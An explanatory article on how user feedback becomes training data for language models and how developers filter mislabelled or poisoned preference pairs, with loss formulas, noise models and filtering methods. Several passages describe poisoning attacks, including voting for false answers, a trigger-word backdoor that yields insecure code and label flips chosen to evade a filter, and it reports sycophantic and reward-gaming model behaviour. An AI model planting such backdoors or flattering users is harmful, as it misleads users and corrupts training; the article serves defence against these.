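# Removing corrupted or poisoned feedback before a deployed model is retrained

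## How user feedback becomes training data and how it goes wrong

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, first learns to write by predicting text. Its developer then trains it on people's judgements of its answers, and this training can continue after release. Users show what they think of an assistant when they press a thumbs-up button, choose between two answers, correct a mistake, or give up and close the window. Developers collect these reactions, add judgements from paid raters, and retrain the model on both. Each round, from collecting new data to releasing a new version, is called an update.

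Some feedback is wrong because users misread answers, click out of habit or approve claims they cannot check. A few users also try to teach the model something false or harmful. Wrong labels, whatever their cause, are called label noise. A mislabelled example has a wrong label through error or carelessness, while a poisoned example is one that someone supplied or altered on purpose to change what the model learns. Data cleaning means finding bad examples before training and removing or correcting them.

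### From a reaction to a new version

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response they like and pick a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into training data. The company logged each response with up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and labeled it 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the researchers raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples. The label 0 is weak evidence that a user disliked a response, since nearly all users press nothing whether they liked it or not.

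The researchers used this set to train a reward model, which scores responses. Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses, but this one learned from reactions to single responses, and its score was the estimated probability of a heart. Then they retrained the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, the reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. The researchers used other reward models, for helpfulness and for safety, in the same way on separate prompts.

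Finally, the developer ran an A/B test, which shows users different versions at random and compares the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128.

Filtering is the stage at which a developer could catch bad feedback, but the researchers did very little of it. They noticed that their reward model penalised proper refusals, because users rarely reward an assistant for turning them down. They used a safety classifier to try to screen out the examples that caused this, saw little improvement, and decided to train without major filtering. Known adversarial examples stayed in the data, and the researchers relied on the safety reward model to offset them.

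Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, document a longer version of the cycle, which Meta ran on the AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger:

1. Meta released a version and logged millions of conversations with it.
2. Automatic filters took out material that broke privacy or safety rules. A sampling program then dropped near-duplicate prompts and held any one character to 3% of the data.
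3. Paid annotators read a selection of the remaining conversations, ranked alternative responses and rewrote poor ones.
4. The researchers trained reward models on the rankings and, separately, on signals from users.
5. They retrained the chat model, first on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on preference pairs, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a reward model scores them.
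6. They compared the result with the previous version on standard benchmarks, in side-by-side human judgements, and on counts of known faults such as needless refusals.
7. They ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each version, before the next cycle began.

The second step removes unsafe, private and redundant text, but it doesn't check whether a user's reaction was right. Nie and colleagues dealt with doubtful reactions mainly by relying on them less. User signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering, so the researchers made the annotators' preferences the main reward. They tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user carried on within ten minutes, which they used only to select training examples.

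OpenAI works in much the same order. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a candidate version of ChatGPT goes through automated tests, trials by in-house experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test before release. Its update of April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a further reward signal. The pace differs widely between companies; Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, put one cycle at the programming-tool company Cursor at about five hours. Many organisations cannot afford the cycle at all. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out, every change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, calls for a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. (Their own company makes a memory system that avoids such changes.)

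### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user means to give: a rating, a thumbs-down, a choice between two answers, or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the developer infers a judgement. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues track whether the assistant's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. Tablan and colleagues list similar signs from office work, such as a customer accepting the proposed solution or an employee having to edit the AI's draft before sending it. Rephrasing a question and leaving the conversation are also implicit feedback. The distinction is not always clear, and Han and colleagues call hearts implicit even though a user who presses one clearly means to judge something.

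Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but the answer depends on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings of two responses with direct rankings of the same two and found that the ratings and rankings disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. A label that looks wrong under one form of question may therefore be right under another.

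Implicit feedback must be interpreted before it can serve as a label, and developers can use another language model to do this. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) gives instructions for one such procedure. The model first classifies the user's reaction as a clear or unclear verdict on the assistant's result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence, thanks for the effort, and moving on without comment all count as unclear. Only a clear verdict gets a score: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 where one part missed the request, and 0 for wrong. "Thanks for trying" would therefore produce no label, whereas a cruder system might record it as a success.

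A single reply can also contain several messages. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each reply into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original task. In its example, a user corrects a fact, sets a length limit, suggests a kitchen analogy and asks for an unrelated poem. The correction and the limit are requirements that any valid answer had to meet. The analogy is a refinement that suits this case and perhaps few others, and the poem request supports no change to the model. Giving the whole reply one score would mix these parts together.

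The benefit of training on user feedback is uncertain. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extracted implicit feedback from WildChat and LMSYS, two large collections of logged conversations. Training on the content of the feedback, and not only on whether it was positive or negative, improved performance on the short questions in the MTBench benchmark but not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) defends the value of what users write. Its experiments include revising responses with the user's feedback and revising them from the conversation alone. If its title claim is right, a developer who discards all user feedback loses information that no automatic judge can recover.

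### Preference pairs and the formulas that use them

The standard unit of feedback is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses and a label saying which one the rater preferred. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, write it as (x, y_c, y_r), where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. A reward model r gives each response a score r(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

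P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

In training, the developer has the choices and wants the scores. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and for one preference pair it is:

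loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. When the gap is +2, the model's ranking matches the label and the loss is about 0.13. When the gap is −2, the ranking contradicts the label and the loss is about 2.13. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair affects the model's update, is about seven times steeper in the second case. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore has more influence on that training step than a correct one would have had.

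Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a score it uses the change in a response's probability, measured against a reference copy of the model that stays fixed:

h(x, y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × [h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r)])

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference copy, and β is a positive number that sets the scale. If training starts from the reference copy, both values of h are zero and the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Neither loss includes a check that the label is correct, so if the two responses are swapped, training favours the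 worse one.

### Kinds of bad example

Yeh and Li's definition of low-quality preference data includes both unreliable labels and poor prompts or responses. The distinction matters because relabelling, which keeps a suspect pair but reverses its label, can fix the pair only if the rejected response should have been preferred.

Reversing a label works when the rater simply preferred the wrong response. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) reread part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of human comparisons. In one conversation, the user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for more suggestions. The chosen response continues to discuss board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The researchers count this as a clear rater mistake, and reversing the label would correct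 it. But the user's logged question was "Are there any others you'd recommend?", which a rater could fairly take as a request for more board games.

Careless labels are harder to document, because logs do not record whether users were paying attention. The heart reactions at Meta are close to a documented case. Han and colleagues found that users often gave a heart to close the conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Such a heart is weak evidence of the answer's quality, but training treated it as praise. In the version with the largest weight on hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished. Reversing these labels would be no better, because giving a heart without judging the answer does not imply disliking it. The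 examples need to be relabelled or removed.

In some pairs, both responses are bad. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which each response gave usable advice on killing birds or cheating in exams. The raters could not mark both as bad, so they had to pick one arbitrarily. Training on either label favours one harmful response over the other, so relabelling only changes which one. The pair has to be removed, or someone has to write a better response, as Meta's annotators do.

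Uninformed approval comes from a person who tries to judge a response but lacks the knowledge to do so. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers that varied in assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. The tone skewed how many factual errors people perceived. Meta's hearts show a related weakness. Users gave them to factual answers they believed were correct, and the resulting reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses. Relabelling helps here only if somebody has checked the facts and the other response gets them right. Agreement between raters is a weak safeguard, because raters with the same gap in their knowledge may well agree.

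The remaining cases are deliberate. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can write prompts and vote on the answers but has no direct access to the training data. By voting for false answers over true ones, the attacker could teach a model about an invented animal called a "wag", plant false financial news, or make the model write insecure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved. The main experiments used a small model and 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them malicious, which is a far larger share than one person could reach in the logs of a popular service. In principle, relabelling repairs a poisoned pair of answers, because the rejected answer is the true one, but such pairs are hard to find.

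Attackers can also use poisoned content to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In a hypothetical example, an attacker adds pairs to a dataset in which the prompt contains an odd code word and the chosen response is insecure code, while ordinary prompts keep their normal labels. The trained model then passes the usual tests but writes insecure code when someone types the word. Hillel and colleagues note that earlier attacks on preference data typically assumed an adversary who controls both the prompt and the response. Relabelling is of limited use against an attacker who writes both responses in a pair, since both can be harmful. Poisoned content can also work without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) steered a model towards mentioning a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably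 by adding poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original dataset.

### Precision, recall and rare errors

A filter can miss bad examples or flag good ones. Recall measures the first kind of error and is the share of bad examples that the filter flags. Precision measures the second and is the share of flagged examples that are actually bad. When bad examples are rare, a filter with high recall can still have very low precision.

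In a hypothetical set of 100,000 preference pairs, 1% are bad. A filter catches 90% of the bad pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad pairs | Good pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged and removed | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Kept | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

The filter removed 900 of the 1,000 bad pairs, so its recall is 90%. It removed 5,850 pairs in total, so its precision is only about 15%, and eleven of every thirteen pairs removed were good. Good pairs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them produces 4,950 false alarms, more than the total number of bad pairs.

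Removing the 5,850 flagged pairs may still be worth it, because the share of bad pairs falls from 1% to about 0.1% and the developer loses 5% of the good data. Relabelling them would make the data much worse. Even if every bad pair were a simple reversal, relabelling would correct 900 labels but make 4,950 correct ones wrong, raising the number of wrong labels from 1,000 to 5,050. Reversing labels reduces the number of wrong ones only when the filter's precision is above 50%. If 20% of the labels were wrong to begin with, the same filter would have a precision of 82%, and relabelling would cut the number of wrong labels from 20,000 to 6,000.

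A developer does not know these figures in advance. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can recheck a sample of the flagged pairs. Recall is much harder to estimate, because only about one in 940 of the kept pairs is bad, so a reviewer who rechecks 1,000 of them can expect to find about one. The hundred bad pairs that remain may be harmless if they are scattered mistakes by many raters, but they are more worrying if one person supplied them all with the same aim.

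### Five views on suspect feedback

Researchers and developers disagree about how to handle suspect feedback. Some would remove examples if the labels look wrong or if a fault in the trained model is traced back to them. Others would assess the people who gave the feedback and give reliable raters more weight than erratic or hostile ones. A third group would keep every example and change the training, for instance by using a robust loss, an objective designed to limit the harm done by wrong labels. Some researchers regard much of the apparent noise as real disagreement between people, which the model should learn as disagreement. Still others would rely mainly on testing the updated model's behavior before it reaches users.

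## How errors in human preferences differ from sensor noise

Several methods for cleaning feedback resemble older ones that engineers use on sensor data, such as discarding readings that look impossible and giving more weight to precise instruments than to crude ones. These methods work on sensors because engineers know a good deal about how instruments fail. People who rate a chatbot's answers make different kinds of errors, so a filter built for sensor noise can remove good labels and keep bad ones.

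### How engineers clean sensor readings

The simplest model of a sensor has three parts:

reading = true value + bias + random error

The bias is the same in every reading, while the random error changes from one reading to the next and averages zero. The standard deviation, s, describes the random error's typical size. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68% of them are smaller than s in magnitude and 99.7% are smaller than 3s.

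A hypothetical thermometer reads 0.4 degrees too high on average and has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. To remove the bias by calibration, an engineer puts the thermometer in melting ice, finds that the readings average 0.4 degrees instead of 0, and subtracts 0.4 from every later reading. Calibration requires a reference whose true value the engineer already knows.

Averaging reduces the random error. If the errors are independent, meaning that one doesn't help predict another, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single reading. With 100 readings, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 degrees to 0.05. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, which is the same in all 100.

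Engineers use outlier rejection to handle faults such as a loose wire. They predict the next reading from the earlier ones and reject the actual reading if it lies too many standard deviations from the prediction. If the prediction is 20 degrees and the thermometer shows 23, the difference is six standard deviations, which random error almost never produces. A limit of three standard deviations rejects only about one good reading in 370. But if the prediction is wrong because somebody opened a window and the room cooled, the rule rejects correct readings.

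### A person treated as an instrument

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone applied much the same model to human judgement, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Psychologists had long asked people which of two weights felt heavier. Thurstone's method also covered things with no physical scale, such as the excellence of pupils' work. He assumed that each item has a fixed value, v, on a mental scale. Whenever a person considers the item, the impression it makes is that value plus a random error, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. If the errors are normal and independent, with the same standard deviation s, then:

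P(A over B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / (s√2))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The 1952 Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but replaces Φ with the sigmoid, which has nearly the same shape. A reward model's score corresponds to a position on Thurstone's mental scale.

The idea extends to graded answers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modelled labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" as intervals on the scale of score gaps, and learned the boundaries between intervals from the data. For new comparisons, the model's prediction was within one level of the person's answer about 85% of the time.

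Human raters are most like a noisy sensor when they all judge the same quality, can perceive it, and err independently. A developer can then make up for noisy labels by collecting more of them, just as an engineer takes more readings. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied how well DPO and related methods tolerate two kinds of noise. In the first, every label flips with the same probability. In the second, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, but every score gap is divided by a constant, which moves the probability of each choice closer to 50%. In both cases, if the preferences are clear-cut and the examples plentiful, the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even when the noise is heavy. This no longer holds as the share of wrong labels approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information. The proof also assumes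 a simple dataset whose examples form two clusters, and most user feedback is messier.

### Most comparisons have no reference

A developer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but no independent record shows which of two condolence letters is better. Without such a record, the developer cannot measure a rater's bias and subtract it.

Comparing responses removes bias that affects them all equally. A thermometer that reads 0.4 degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer, and a rater who is equally generous to every response still ranks them correctly. The harmful biases are those that favour one response over the other.

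In *PreferenceNet*, Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021) set the standard for correct answers themselves. They told 140 people in the United States that an advertising auction is fair if it shows each advertisement to two groups at equal rates. Each participant then judged whether 30 scenarios were fair. Every scenario had a numerical unfairness score, so the researchers could compare error rates in easy and hard cases. Errors were most common near the boundary between fair and unfair and became rarer further away, roughly as Thurstone's curve predicts, but about 15% of answers were wrong even in clear cases.

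The researchers concluded that human understanding of fairness is inherently noisy. Participants received $1.92 for finishing the survey, however quickly they did it, so careless answering could also have produced the errors. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so 30% of the answers would have to be random for carelessness to explain the entire 15% error rate.

Even this reference was incomplete, because the definition supplied only the scale. The researchers took the boundary, a score of about 0.7, from the participants' own answers. If all the participants had been too lenient, the boundary would have been too lenient as well, and their leniency would not have counted as error.

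### Errors depend on what is compared

The thermometer's random error had the same standard deviation at every temperature. In the Bradley-Terry model, the share of labels that go against the better response depends on how much better it is:

| Score gap between the responses | Labels against the better response |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.2% |

With a gap of 0.2, nearly half the labels favour the slightly worse response. This can happen even when every rater reads both responses carefully, because they find little difference between them.

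The error rate of a dataset therefore depends on how close its paired responses are, as well as on its raters. If half the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 3, about 25% of the labels will favor the worse response even if every rater is careful. This makes published noise rates hard to interpret. Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in Anthropic-HH above 25%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives an estimate of 39%, or 125,334 of 321,600 pairs. Rates like these could come from careless raters or from careful raters choosing between very similar responses.

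### Raters share errors

Averaging thermometer readings reduces random error because the errors point in different directions and cancel. Raters often err in the same direction, so averaging their judgments doesn't remove the errors they share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, such as raters' tendency to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer a fluent wrong answer. Flattery also influences many users at once, as OpenAI found when its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic.

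The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose each rater's error has variance s² (the square of the standard deviation) and any two raters' errors have correlation c. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means they are identical. Each error then behaves like the sum of two parts: one that all raters share, with variance cs², and one that belongs to the individual, with variance (1 − c)s². Averaging over n raters divides the individual part by n and leaves the shared part alone:

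variance of the mean = s² [c + (1 − c)/n]

With c = 0.2 and 100 raters, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. Five independent raters would give 0.2, so the 100 raters are equivalent to slightly fewer than five independent ones. Ten raters with the same correlation are already equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and hiring more than 100 would never raise that number above five.

Adding more raters can make a wrong result look more certain. In a hypothetical comparison, a short answer is better than a long one by half a point, so 62% of unbiased raters would choose it. If length makes the long answer look a point better than it is, only 38% would choose the short one, and a majority vote of 101 of these biased raters would pick the long one more than 99% of the time.

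### Missing information, different aims and strategic answers

People often rate things they cannot inspect, whereas a thermometer is in direct contact with what it measures. For example, customers sometimes thank an AI agent for a task it failed to complete, because they see its message and not the result.

People may also want different things. Two thermometers in rooms at different temperatures can both be right, but their average is wrong for both rooms. Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore use a program that sorts users into a small number of groups with similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each group. Pooling the labels within a group evens out scattered mistakes while preserving consistent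 differences between groups. The program grouped users more accurately than earlier methods in simulations, where the researchers had set the users' preferences and so knew the right grouping. With real users, a developer does not know how many groups there are.

A person can also choose an answer for the effect it will have. A user who dislikes refusals might mark down every refusal, even those that seem justified. The votes for false claims about the invented "wag" were strategic too. An ordinary sensor error doesn't depend on how the engineer plans to use the reading, whereas a strategic rater may change tactics when the developer changes the filter.

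### Real sensors share some of these faults

Human errors differ less from those of real sensors than from those in the simple model. Sensors drift as they age, so engineers must recalibrate them. Many have larger errors at larger readings. Sensors of the same type can also fail together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus froze in nearly the same position. The flight computers acted on the two that agreed and pushed the nose down. Attackers can also spoof a satellite-navigation receiver by broadcasting false signals.

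Much of the difference between preference errors and sensor noise is one of degree, and some of the engineers' remedies carry over. Engineers add a sensor that works on another principle, and a developer can likewise check users' ratings against fact-checkers or program tests. But engineers can also check a doubtful sensor against a laboratory reference, and they agree on what temperature is. With preferences, people may dispute both the reference and what is being measured.

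### Errors that depend on the content

Researchers in machine learning have their own way of classifying wrong labels. In their 2014 survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen sorted errors by what the chance of a wrong label depends on:

- It may depend on nothing, so that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Slips of the finger come close to this.
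- It may depend on the true label. A rater who tends to choose the left-hand response makes most errors when the right-hand one is better.
- It may depend on the content of the example. Raters make more errors when two responses are close in quality, or when the worse one is longer.

Many errors in preference data depend on the content. However, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that most existing methods for noisy labels assume the error rate depends at most on the true label.

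Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when labelling errors depend on what is being compared. They trained simulated robots to walk or run from comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program labelled each pair correctly, and they then flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, choosing pairs at random in some runs and by their content in others. They trained the robots with RIME, a method designed for random flips. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that fit, and reverses those that strongly conflict with it.

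With 30% of the labels flipped, the robots earned these average rewards (higher is better):

| Pairs with flipped labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with a large difference in joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model could barely rank | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements that were also hard to rank | 369 | 295 | 156 |

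Rewards on HalfCheetah and Quadruped were lower with every content-dependent error pattern than with random flips, while rewards on Walker were higher. At a noise rate of 10%, content-dependent errors lowered the reward more than random ones in 83% of the comparisons. Each average reward comes from five runs, with a standard deviation often above 100, so small differences in the table mean little.

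Errors on close pairs are hard for RIME to find because neither label would conflict strongly with the prediction. When the predicted gap is 0.2, the loss is 0.60 for a label that fits and 0.80 for one that doesn't. When the gap is 3, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05, so a wrong label stands out. But the experiment was harsher than real ambiguity because the researchers flipped every label among the pairs that the reward model found hardest to rank, whereas people who can't tell two responses apart should still be right about half the time.

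Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME missed first place in 94% of the conditions on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The researchers present these figures as a sign of how hard such noise is to filter. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against RIME.

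In another experiment, AI models that can interpret images did the labelling for a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The smallest model got 46% of the labels wrong, but the controller trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on labels randomly flipped at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm, so the number of wrong labels is a poor measure of the damage they do.

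### Measured error rates and their yardsticks

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives an early measurement of human mistake rates, at 5–10%. Contractors watched pairs of video game clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the one in which the program played better, or called the clips equal or impossible to compare. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers identified mistakes, but they probably used the game's own score, since their simulated raters followed it.

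The researchers tested the effect of such mistakes by having the simulated raters make them at various rates. In most games, a rate of 5–10% had little effect. Yet programs trained by the human raters did clearly worse than those trained by the simulated ones in three of the nine games: Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the humans cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the program sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which didn't lower the game's score, and the program became passive. That game was also unusually sensitive to random mistakes. Many of these labels were wrong when judged by the score, although the raters had chosen what they meant to choose.

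More recently, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher figure for human labels on a task from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. In this task, the hand has to turn a pen to a target position. The human labels contradicted the task's built-in reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The researchers call these contradictions noise and describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

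Random error doesn't easily explain a 60% rate of disagreement with the reward, because a rater who tossed a coin would contradict it only half the time. Chance could add a few points in a small dataset, but otherwise something must have led the raters to favor clips with lower reward. They may all have misread the clips in the same way, or they may have valued a steady grip or a smooth movement that the reward ignores. Developers would have little reason to collect human labels if the reward already captured everything they wanted.

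The training results are inconclusive. Yang and colleagues used these labels to train a controller that scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second, measured by the reward that most of the labels contradicted. In a separate test on walking robots, all the methods they compared got worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. The pen labels therefore seem to have done less harm than random flips would have. But pen training also rewarded the controller for imitating recorded movements, so the labels may have contributed little to its score.

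Having several raters label the same pairs could help separate the explanations. If two raters each contradict the reward 60% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree on only 52% of the pairs. Agreement on 90% would point to a shared standard or a shared misperception, and the developer could ask the raters which it was.

### What the differences mean for a filter

Outlier rejection works only weakly on preference labels. A thermometer reading can be six standard deviations from its prediction, but a preference label has two possible values, so it can only agree with the prediction or contradict it. A contradiction is more suspicious when the predicted reward gap between the two options is larger. Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model on the assumption that 10% of answers are random. On that assumption, random answers make up 11% of contradicting labels when the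 gap is 0.2, 54% when it is 3, and 96% when it is 6. Removing every contradicting label will therefore discard many honest labels on close pairs. Removing them only when the predicted gap is large will be more precise, but it will miss careless labels on close pairs.

Removing honest contrary labels also distorts the scores. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and split 73 to 27. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of about 1. If a filter removes 18 of the 27 minority labels, the estimated gap rises to about 2.1. If it removes all 27, the estimate grows without limit, because a larger gap always fits the remaining labels better. A filter for contrary labels trims only one side, whereas trimming extreme temperature readings evenly on both sides leaves the average roughly unchanged.

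The reward model that makes the predictions has usually learned from the same labels, so it can share their errors. If most raters prefer long answers, the model will learn to score them higher, and the filter will flag the people who correctly chose the short one. The developer needs evidence that doesn't share the error, such as a fact-check or a comparison between answers of equal length. Even a small set of pairs with verified answers can serve as a partial reference, though only for questions whose answers can be verified.

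Telling different aims from carelessness requires looking at who gave the labels. If one person's contrary labels are scattered across all kinds of pairs, carelessness is a reasonable guess. If nearly all of them favour the shorter response, that person probably prefers short answers, and removing the labels would erase that preference from the data.

Strategic raters can exploit a filter whose rule they know. Li and colleagues simulated this by flipping the labels that the RIME filter was least likely to catch. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average reward on HalfCheetah was 26, compared with 309 for random flips. On Walker, however, targeted flips did less damage: the reward was 217 with targeted flips and 120 with random ones. The simulated attacker knew both the correct labels and the reward model's predictions. Someone who votes for false answers on purpose usually knows which answer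 is true, but would have to guess what the reward model predicts.

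## The case for removing suspect labels

A developer who finds a suspect label can delete the example before training. Supporters argue that many labels are plainly wrong, that a model trained on the rest of the data can often be used to find them, and that deleting some good examples too does little harm.

Some labels are hard to defend on any view of what users want. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a pair from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in which the prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The chosen response begins with the right number but continues with a long series of other problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The paper's method estimates the probability that each label is right, which was about 4% for this one.

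Deletion is also safer than relabelling when a filter flags many good pairs. The four detectors below look for bad labels before the final training run, whereas influence functions start from a fault in the trained model.

### Cross-checking by folds

Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, described a filter that works with any learning program. For preference pairs, the steps are:

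1. Split the pairs at random into four equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a reward model on three of the folds.
3. Use it to score both responses in every pair of the fourth fold.
4. Flag a pair if the rejected response gets the higher score.
5. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then delete the flagged pairs and train the final model on the rest.

Each model checks only pairs it didn't train on, so a pair's own label can't influence the prediction. The check takes four training runs, each on three quarters of the data, or about as much computing as three full runs. It assumes that correct labels follow patterns a model can learn from other pairs, and that wrong labels break those patterns.

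Brodley and Friedl tested the filter on satellite measurements of vegetation from 3,398 places, each with one of 11 types of land cover as its label. They switched some training labels between types that are easy to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. Three different learning programs then cross-checked the labels. A majority filter deleted an example if at least two programs contradicted its label, and a consensus filter deleted it only if all three did. The researchers then trained a classifier that gives each new place the label of the most similar training example. Its accuracy on test data without added errors was:

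| Training labels switched | No filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| 6.8% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| 14.2% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| 29.4% | 67.3% | 75.0% | 72.9% |

With 14.2% of the labels switched, the majority filter recovered 8.5 of the 10.8 points of accuracy lost. When no labels were switched, filtering hardly changed the accuracy, which supports the claim that mistaken deletions do little harm. The test was easier than real feedback in one respect, because the researchers chose at random which examples to mislabel within the easily confused types.

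The choice between the two voting rules depends on whether it is worse to delete good examples or keep bad ones. Suppose three programs err independently, and each flags 10% of the good examples and misses 20% of the bad ones. The majority filter would delete 2.8% of the good examples and miss 10% of the bad ones. The consensus filter would delete only 0.1% of the good examples but miss 49% of the bad ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend consensus when data is scarce and majority voting when it is plentiful. A popular chatbot has plenty of feedback overall but may have very little on unusual kinds of request.

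### Confident learning

Plain cross-checking flags a pair even if the model favours the other response by only 51% to 49%. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from the same held-out predictions but require stronger evidence. They set a threshold for each class, the category that a label names:

t_j = the average predicted probability of class j among examples labelled j

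The method flags an example as a likely j if it has a label other than j and the model gives j a probability of at least t_j, the threshold for that class. When several classes pass their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. If the model is overconfident about a class, that class's threshold also rises, so the overconfidence doesn't cause many false alarms.

A preference pair has only two classes, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, the two thresholds should be nearly equal, so the rule effectively uses one threshold, the model's average confidence in the recorded labels. If that average is 0.72, the filter flags a pair when the model gives the reverse of its label a probability of 0.85 but keeps it when that probability is 0.65, even though the model disagrees with the label in both cases.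 Under the Bradley-Terry model, the filter flags pairs with a reward gap of about −0.94 or lower.

This margin keeps the filter from removing honest labels on close pairs. When two responses differ by 0.2 points, an accurate model gives the more popular choice a probability of only 55%, so the filter keeps the label whichever response the rater chose.

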